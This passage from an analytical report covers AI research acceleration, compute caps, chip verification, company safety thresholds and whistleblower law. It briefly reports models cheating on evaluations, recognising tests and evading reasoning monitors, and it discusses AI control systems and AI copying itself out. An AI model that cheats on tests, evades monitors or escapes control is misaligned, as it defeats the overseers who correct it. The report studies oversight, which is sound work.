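Caps may well be more effective than these figures suggest. Barnett could not count failed experiments, and often could not count later tests at larger scale. He also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if hardware needs keep growing too, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, which would make the cap less effective.

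A count of innovations also doesn't measure how much each one improves efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training small language models with and without important innovations. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

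Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the difference could come from innovations that help more as compute grows. Compared with an older design called the LSTM, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. When they extrapolated to the compute of a notable 2023 model, the total gain from all the innovations they considered was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data. They therefore think that limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers working under such limits could also miss good ideas, because a method that is excellent at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

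The two studies are compatible because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the innovation helps once found. The transformer's inventors, for example, needed only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight chips, so even a strict cap would have let them discover it. Yet the transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain in the second study, and its benefit was far larger at 2023 scale than in small models. A training cap can therefore withhold much of the benefit of a discovery that took little compute. But anyone who later escapes the cap can still use the discovery, which is a reason to restrict research as well.

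The benefit a cap withholds depends on where governments set it. The 2023 compute level in the extrapolation is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, only slightly above the point where the draft treaty starts to require approval. Developers could therefore have obtained most of the study's historical gains by training below that point without approval, and the draft would withhold only the further gains that appear at larger scales. The extrapolation also extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023.

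The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale could limit a software loop even without a treaty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Automated research would then eventually stall until the developer got more compute. A company with a million chips could improve much further before reaching this limit than one under the treaty.

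### Checking what chips are doing

The draft lists several ways to check how companies use their chips. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators could declare what each chip was doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check the declaration. If the technical body could not verify a facility's chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

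Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference. This would obstruct large training runs, but ordinary services could keep running, and so could AI systems doing research. Monitoring built into the chips might eventually replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues expect it will take two to five more years to develop a version that could withstand a state trying to cheat.

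Research from 2026 shows that methods for monitoring AI chips still need much work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, since large training runs draw high power for long periods, but says that identifying AI work specifically would require other signals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the harder case of an operator hiding training inside work declared as serving customers. It reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and non-AI work, including hidden training. Testing one chip is useful, but a treaty would need a method that worked across thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to defeat it.

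*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. This could help inspectors check what a company sends to its customers, but AI systems doing research inside the building might send very little across the link. They are also hard to distinguish from a customer service chatbot, because both run inference. Inspectors would probably need to see what the models were working on, and companies and governments would resist that much more strongly than they would resist a power meter.

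### Objections and replies

The boundary of forbidden research is vague, because someone has to decide when an improvement is "significant", or when a better tool for biology also advances general AI. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher accepts that it is hard to verify which AI activities are benign. The draft would let the technical body clarify the boundary as cases arise, and would concentrate on the few people able to do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. An unfamiliar method in an approved training run would also be evidence of forbidden research.

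*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, lists 28 possible mechanisms, including search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Many of them would become less useful as AI took over the research. Interviews work well while a few thousand people do the research, but there would be far fewer people to interview if a small team directed thousands of AI researchers. The research ban would therefore be easiest to enforce before a software loop began.

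Restricting research also threatens free inquiry. Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but consider a narrow one necessary to prevent superintelligence. They cite the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private company. Courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. MIRI has itself studied the risk that restrictions on AI research would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because better training methods have many ordinary commercial uses and companies around the world already work on them.

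States may refuse to sign. The researchers concede that the political will does not exist, but MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy until a crisis or public pressure suddenly changes it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the American government to prepare to "pace" automated research through international coordination. Their call suggests some movement inside the industry, but it is still far from a treaty that would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

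Even states that signed might not trust the inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries gather their own intelligence, and it permits sabotage or military action as a last resort.

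MIRI suggests reaching the treaty in stages. The two countries would first track chips domestically and share limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This is more politically realistic, but a software loop could run during the early stages without either country noticing.

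## Company commitments triggered by faster research

The draft treaty would restrict research before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming, so governments that doubt the danger have little reason to sign it. Under a warning-based strategy, the parties agree now on a warning sign and on measures that take effect only if it appears. Parties that think an explosion is unlikely can accept this because they expect never to have to carry out the measures.

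*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of that company's rules, describes "if-then" commitments, which require a company to have matching safeguards if a model passes a stated level of ability. The frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set such thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A software-only explosion would eventually cross them, even if measured training compute stayed the same. But this strategy fails if the warning sign comes too late or if nobody has prepared the safeguards.

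### The three companies' thresholds

| | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of AI progress in one | The company pursues goals in its public safety roadmap |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI does the research without people, or progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Safeguards during development as well |
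| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version | Progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Stronger security for the model |

Each company judges its own models. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Anthropic, however, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it aims to have credible, independent parties review its risk reports.

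In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the consequences of crossing its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework, lists what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do. For automated research, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group, this means pursuing the relevant goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Anthropic considers those goals ambitious but achievable. It could apparently cross the threshold, keep training and still honour this promise, as long as it was working on the goals.

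*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is a fair defence, because a promise that a company will abandon under competition does little to restrain it. But abandoning the old commitments would at least have been a public event, and under the new policy a company under pressure has fewer hard commitments to drop.

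Under the firmer rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For self-improvement, the High rule protects people early only if OpenAI applies it to internal deployment, because that is where models automate research.

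Google DeepMind's concern is somewhat different and centres on people misusing models that can accelerate AI progress, which could lead to someone building or spreading other powerful models unsafely. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's description of this risk.

### Declarations up to December 2026

OpenAI has determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, while the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the determination, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it is deploying externally, so an unreleased model may have met the threshold earlier.

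The tests were mostly small versions of real research work. OpenAI asked the models to work out why its own experiments had failed, to write faster code for one of its chips, and to improve an already-trained model on a fixed budget. Another test was to speed up the training of a small language model. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87%, making training about 1.75 times as fast, while Sol cut it by 14.59%, making it about 1.17 times as fast. This is a large difference between two models released on the same day, but it is only weak evidence of how much faster OpenAI as a whole would work. thezvi thinks the tests are informative enough only when combined with experience from internal use.

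Before expanding internal use of Astra in its programming tool Codex, OpenAI also evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that the precautions would be enough when it mattered most. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both tendencies weaken the kind of safeguard that a self-improvement threshold is supposed to trigger.

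Anthropic does not appear to have declared its threshold crossed by early December 2026. Its public August report put the speed-up below a factor of two, while METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already passed the early warning threshold. Google does not appear to have made a declaration either. In October, however, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, as therandomarchivist recounts.

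OpenAI rated what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast progress is going, so these positions don't show which company is furthest ahead. The companies also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some include any contribution by AI to better models, while others include only a fully autonomous process.

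### How much progress fits into a response

Research continues during all four steps of a response: measurement, disclosure, decision and enforcement. If it runs at *a* times the old pace and the response takes a time T, then, counted at the old pace:

progress during the response = a × T

Anthropic's pace rose around October 2025, and about 13 months later METR published its estimate that the new pace was 1.9 times the old one. In that time the company made about 25 months' worth of progress at the old pace (1.9 × 13 ≈ 25). The 13 months cover only measurement and disclosure. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because analysts need several models to distinguish a new trend from one lucky release. But if the company moved at ten times the old pace, it would make 110 weeks' worth of old-pace progress, also about 25 months, during METR's 11-week assessment alone.

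The table adds the remaining steps. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic and one week to publish. The four weeks for a decision and eight for enforcement are optimistic assumptions for a government.

| Step | Weeks taken | Old-pace weeks of progress at 1.9 times | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 11 | 21 | 55 | 110 |
| Disclose | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Decide | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
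| Enforce | 8 | 15 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 46 | 120 | 240 |

A company can respond faster when it has already decided what a warning sign means. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place. The response took weeks instead of months, but nobody outside the company had to verify the finding or force it to act.

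If a safeguard must be working before AI reaches some dangerous level, its trigger has to be set at least *a* × *T* below that level. In the table, this margin is a little under a year of old-pace progress at Anthropic's measured speed, and more than four and a half years at ten times the old pace. An accelerating loop needs a wider margin because *a* keeps rising during the response. If the pace is twice the old one when the trigger fires and then doubles every six months, the 24-week response would allow about 67 weeks of old-pace progress instead of 48.

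### Signs that come before the speed-up

A company crosses a threshold on research speed only after its research has sped up. A lower threshold would trigger earlier, but it could be too low to measure reliably. Suppose safeguards should be working by the time the pace of research has doubled, and the response takes 24 weeks. The trigger has to fire at an acceleration factor of about 1.05 if the pace doubles in six months, or about 1.45 if it doubles in a year. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, and its confidence interval for the company's acceleration factor still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could reliably distinguish 1.05 from no change.

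OpenAI's speed test for its Critical threshold would be met even later. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone could say that the company had met the test. OpenAI does treat this test as a lagging indicator, and the arrival of a superhuman research agent as a leading one.

A speed threshold can also give a false alarm, because a company copying known methods could make two years of progress in one without any feedback loop. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's capability index, and thezvi suggests that some of Anthropic's steeper trend may come from catching up.

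Tests of ability can give earlier warning, and they are getting better at covering the harder parts of research, for which Toner and colleagues had known of no benchmarks. By October 2026, according to therandomarchivist, a benchmark called TasteVal was measuring judgement about which experiments are worth running. One of its measures, based on the compute used for experiments, had recently doubled about every three months, which implies a 16-fold gain over a year. A stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget, was doubling every 14.6 months, which implies a 1.8-fold gain over a year. A trigger based on the wrong measure could therefore be badly timed.

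Early triggers will therefore cause false alarms, and a company that halts training for one loses money and perhaps its lead. Early signs should therefore trigger less disruptive measures, with more disruptive ones reserved for stronger evidence. For example, a company could be required to admit outside assessors when research ability rises, long before it would be required to stop training. Having assessors already inside the company would also shorten the response. If they needed one week instead of 11, the total in the table would fall from 24 weeks to 14, and research at ten times the old pace would make 140 weeks' worth of progress in that time instead of 240.

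Staff surveys work better as these early alarms than as a test of whether a company has crossed a threshold. The speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported were far too high as estimates for the whole company, but they had doubled within a few months, which would have been a good reason to start measuring properly. Staff may understate their speed-ups if they know that a high number could slow down their work, so surveys should not be the only alarm.

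### The minimum mitigations of April 2025

Companies also need to have safety measures ready before a trigger is met. Clymer and colleagues proposed a minimum set after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. They warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If research moves at 1.9 times its earlier pace, two years bring almost as much progress as four years did before, so a company that starts building its safeguards when the trigger is met will probably be too late.

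Their first threshold is AI agents automating most of a company's internal research and engineering. They consider it met when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its researchers and engineers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. They should also be able to detect AI agents grossly misusing compute, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

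Anthropic may already have been close to this threshold in October 2026. METR's best guess about the role of AI implies that without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as the old pace instead of 2 times, a 40% reduction. Laying off half the researchers would slow progress by 50% if progress were proportional to their number, but by only about 29% if λ in the growth model is 0.5. This comparison is crude because layoffs would also leave fewer people to direct the AI agents.

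The second threshold is closer to a software-only intelligence explosion. At this point, AI agents would be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold if software does not improve rapidly.

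Before it does, Clymer and colleagues want developers to rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those seen only in internal systems. They also want security strong enough to stop people from stealing the software and to stop AI systems from copying themselves out. Theft becomes more dangerous at this point because a stolen model could keep improving itself. Governments might also need continuous testing of internal models and new legal powers to intervene quickly. These measures would shorten every part of the response time. However, the proposal doesn't bind any company, and Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

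### Companies as their own judges

A company has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed its own threshold, because crossing it may force the company to spend more, slow down or alarm regulators. Outside review reduces this problem. For example, thezvi notes that OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 showed a slight decline at the High level, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements.

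METR has also reviewed a model against OpenAI's self-improvement threshold. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its June launch and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust, but still concluded that the model did not enable fully automated AI research and was below the Critical threshold.

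That conclusion may well have been right, but it depended on METR's judgement when its main measurement had failed. A policy that requires outside review lets someone without a stake in the launch interpret an ambiguous result, though it doesn't make the capability easier to measure, and it only works if the company gives the reviewer access before deciding what to announce.

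## Employees and whistleblowers as a source of warning

Employees already work inside the company, so they don't need the permission to enter that an outside reviewer does. A researcher who told a regulator that progress had suddenly sped up could let it respond months sooner. For that to work, the researcher has to know what is happening, be willing to speak, have legal protection, hold evidence that others will believe, and reach someone who can act on it.

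### How automation weakens each condition

As AI systems take over the research, fewer people are left to notice when its pace changes. Each supervises only part of the work, and a company can easily keep the parts separate.

The number of informed people matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of making a disclosure that meets all five conditions, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so within *t* years is:

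1 − 0.99^(n × t)

| Informed employees | Chance within a year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 63% |
| 30 | 26% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real colleagues don't decide independently, because they share contracts, managers and friends. But a small team and a fast loop together clearly make a warning less likely. Forethought gave about a 40% chance that full automation would deliver three years of progress within four months, the scenario shown in the last column.

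The remaining employees would also have more to lose. Their shares would be worth far more if the company were pulling ahead, and many would be senior people who had chosen the strategy. Evidence would be harder to get out of the company because much of it would be in AI systems' logs. The secret-explosion essay suggests that a company could also use AI to monitor its staff's computers for attempted leaks.

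If legal protection for whistleblowers depends on a person's job, it can cover fewer people as a company automates its safety work. An official who receives a warning also has less time to understand research that even the company's own staff may only partly follow.

### Who and what SB 53 protects

LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law, which predates SB 53, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. However, a software-only intelligence explosion might not break any law. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting some employees who report certain dangers even if the company has done nothing illegal.

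*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) gives this extra protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a stolen model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly, to include anyone working on information security, or narrowly, to include only staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

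The narrow reading would leave out most of the researchers who train models, though they might be the first to notice that training was becoming much more efficient. SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whom frontier companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour, and does not mention former employees.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control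 of its developer or user.

### Whether fast research alone would count

Suppose a company's research accelerates from two to ten times its old pace in three months, using the same chips. No model has escaped or attacked anyone, and the company has filed every required document on time. A safety researcher reports the change to California's Attorney General.

SB 53 would probably not protect a researcher who reported only the pace of research. The researcher could argue that research this fast would soon produce a model nobody could control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk helps a little, because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from using it, and the researcher needs only reasonable cause for the belief. But the danger has to be specific, and a general fear about where fast research leads is hard to tie to a single incident with a death toll. LawAI worries that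 the threshold will discourage reporting, because the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to calculate.

Employees have a better chance of protection if the company has broken SB 53 itself, because the older law then covers all of them. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, which has to cover risks from internal use. If the framework promises a new risk assessment once research doubles in pace, and the company skips it, any employee can report that. Employees can also report materially false or misleading statements by the company about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

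A case that an AI company's risk report is misleading could be hard to win. An employee who agreed with METR's criticism of Anthropic's public August risk report might have reported the document as misleading, but SB 53 exempts a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic could have replied that the report matched its central estimate.

How well employees are protected when they report acceleration therefore depends heavily on what their company has promised to do about it. If the company's framework is vague, employees have less to report.

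### Who receives the report in California

Under SB 53, covered employees can report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the law does not explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even when danger is imminent. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' own incident reports, but it is not one of the listed recipients for employees reporting a danger that involves no breach of the law.

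The officials who receive the reports may not be able to do much. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public would learn only from anonymised annual summaries, which begin in January 2027.

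Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This could help if senior managers have withheld information from the board. But if progress were ten times faster, each quarter would bring as much of it as 30 months did before. LawAI also expects that companies could often work out who had made an anonymous report.

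Retaliation can be difficult to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for covered employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Courts can also order temporary relief while the case continues. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

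### Europe's channel and the bill in Congress

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive separately protects people from retaliation, including contractors, former employees and, under some conditions, people who go public. According to LawAI, it also covers family members, which matters in an industry where both spouses often work for AI companies.

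The AI Office is better placed than California's Attorney General to act on an employee's report because it can demand documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model. But the employee must suspect a breach of the AI Act, which probably does not cover a model that a company never releases. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the Office, though European employment law would probably offer little protection against an American employer.

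The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader in several ways. It covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. It protects reports about breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal a leading AI system, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. People could take these reports to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress.

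Sayidali and colleagues argue that the bill's standard suits AI much better than California's, because American courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before an employee may report it. The bill's inclusion of national security also helps, since a company that suddenly pulled far ahead could upset the balance of power between countries. But the bill protects reports about a failure to respond to a danger, so if a company was accelerating quickly while taking many precautions, the employee would have to explain why the precautions were inadequate.

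| | SB 53 and California's older law | EU channel and directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Certain safety staff for dangers, all employees for breaches | Employees, former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Three kinds of catastrophic risk, and breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and poor responses to serious dangers |
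| Would rapid acceleration alone count? | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |
| Position in November 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |

A successful complainant under the federal bill would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. Relief could be slow, because the employee would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court only if there was no final decision within 180 days. That wait may be acceptable for an employment dispute, but the employee would risk a long period without income.

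Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July, 50 to 46, for reasons unrelated to AI.

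Grassley then tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports. A single senator's objection can block a bill under this procedure, and such objections stopped several other bills that week, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November.

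Congress could also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its whistleblower clauses would survive only if the final wording of the federal law did not override them.

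### What outsiders learned in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

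Outsiders learned from the exit dispute that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise silence and put their equity at stake. The claim concerned contracts, so documents could settle it, and the company could fix the problem without revealing anything about its technology. Outsiders learned from the letter that employees felt unable to speak, but not what any unreleased model could do.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post about it drew more than 125 million views. He had spent three years researching pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to notice faster progress. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic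 researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that many executives and senior researchers were more fearful in private than in the press.

This was mostly information about what insiders believed. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that competition would eventually force companies to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises an interview in which he said that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. He also described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere.

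The company's response may have been more informative than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was a senior employee still at the company, so his admission is hard to dismiss as a grudge.

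Outsiders could not tell from either statement how fast Anthropic's research was going. They learned that only from METR's estimate about two months later. Coxon may not have known the figure, and confidentiality might have kept him from publishing it if he had. His warning gave officials a reason to investigate, but little help in deciding whether a threshold had been crossed.

Former employees of AI companies also testified to New York City's council in October 2026. A city council can give witnesses a public platform, but it has no general power to inspect a frontier developer's research or make the developer slow down. Even if the testimony were detailed, a state or federal body would have to act on it.

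### Hype, error and trade secrets

A claim that AI has begun to improve itself can sound like advertising, because it implies that the company is ahead of its rivals. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. This was easier to believe because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

But a sincere employee can still be wrong. If an Anthropic employee had given a regulator the 12-fold figure from the staff polls as a measure of the company's acceleration, the warning would have been badly exaggerated.

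Records would be much more convincing. An employee could use them to show that the compute needed to reach a fixed score had fallen threefold in six months, or that the company had moved a large share of its chips to AI researchers. But such records may be trade secrets. Anthropic defended its redactions of METR's report partly by saying that the causes of its speed-up were commercially sensitive, and it could say the same about an employee's documents.

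American trade secret law lets people disclose secrets to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Faster AI progress would not by itself qualify. The federal whistleblower bill would not clearly solve this, since it protects only "lawful" acts and contains no separate permission to take confidential files. An employee might therefore be protected for describing a danger but not for supplying the evidence needed to make the warning credible.

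### The argument that large projects leak

Sceptics of a hidden intelligence explosion can argue that big secrets rarely last, and that AI researchers talk more than most employees. An Anthropic employee told a journalist about the company's unreleased model from 2022. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 call for governments to prepare to pace automated research. Coxon and Hubinger spoke under their own names. A company that suddenly separated its teams and restricted access to information might also alarm its employees into talking.

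This is a good reason to think outsiders would hear something, but a weaker reason to think they would understand much of it. AI companies had said for months that AI was speeding up their work, yet METR's finding surprised well-informed people, including its own team.

The growth rate may have gone unreported more because employees didn't know it than because they kept it secret. A leak can easily reveal that a model exists, because many people have used it. A growth rate is known only after someone has gathered the data and calculated it, which took METR 11 weeks even with Anthropic's help. Most employees could honestly have said that work felt faster, but not by how much.

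Even an imprecise leak can be useful, however, if it prompts officials to investigate while many people are still involved in the research.

### Contact with regulators and agreed evidence

The right-to-warn letter called for companies to let current and former employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Regular conversations with officials could be easier still for employees, because answering a question takes less courage than starting a complaint. METR's interviews at Anthropic worked this way, though only by invitation. A regulator with a legal right to speak to staff privately could do the same.

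Such contact would need wider protection than SB 53 provides. LawAI's ideal law would protect anyone able to spot a serious risk and anyone who helps a government investigation. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation for reporting such a risk or helping an investigation. LawAI also wants California's agencies to have access to specialists who can assess employees' reports.

Regulators and employees could also agree in advance on what would count as evidence of dangerous acceleration. A regulator might announce that it would be justified in inspecting a company if the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score fell threefold within six months. The law could protect anyone who reported such a fall, even if they could not describe a specific catastrophe. Employees would know what to look for and whom to contact, and the regulator would have less reason to mistake their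 reports for hype. Employees could also report the figure without revealing the methods behind it.

A company could defeat this agreement by never calculating the number, or by showing it to only a few people. The agreement would work much better if the company also had a duty to calculate the number.

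## Deterrence between states by threat of sabotage

A government could oversee companies on its territory more easily if they agreed to provide evidence. A foreign rival has no such arrangement, but it could threaten to sabotage any project it considered too dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They think the United States and China are already in this standoff and should both work to preserve it.

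### How the threat would work

The argument is that states will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because the rival may be able to dominate every other country if it controls the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore watch the rival's projects closely, and a state that sees a bid for dominance threatens sabotage. If the project continues, that state carries out the threat, beginning with covert disruption and moving to open attack only if that fails. A rival that expects this response should decide that the bid isn't worth starting.

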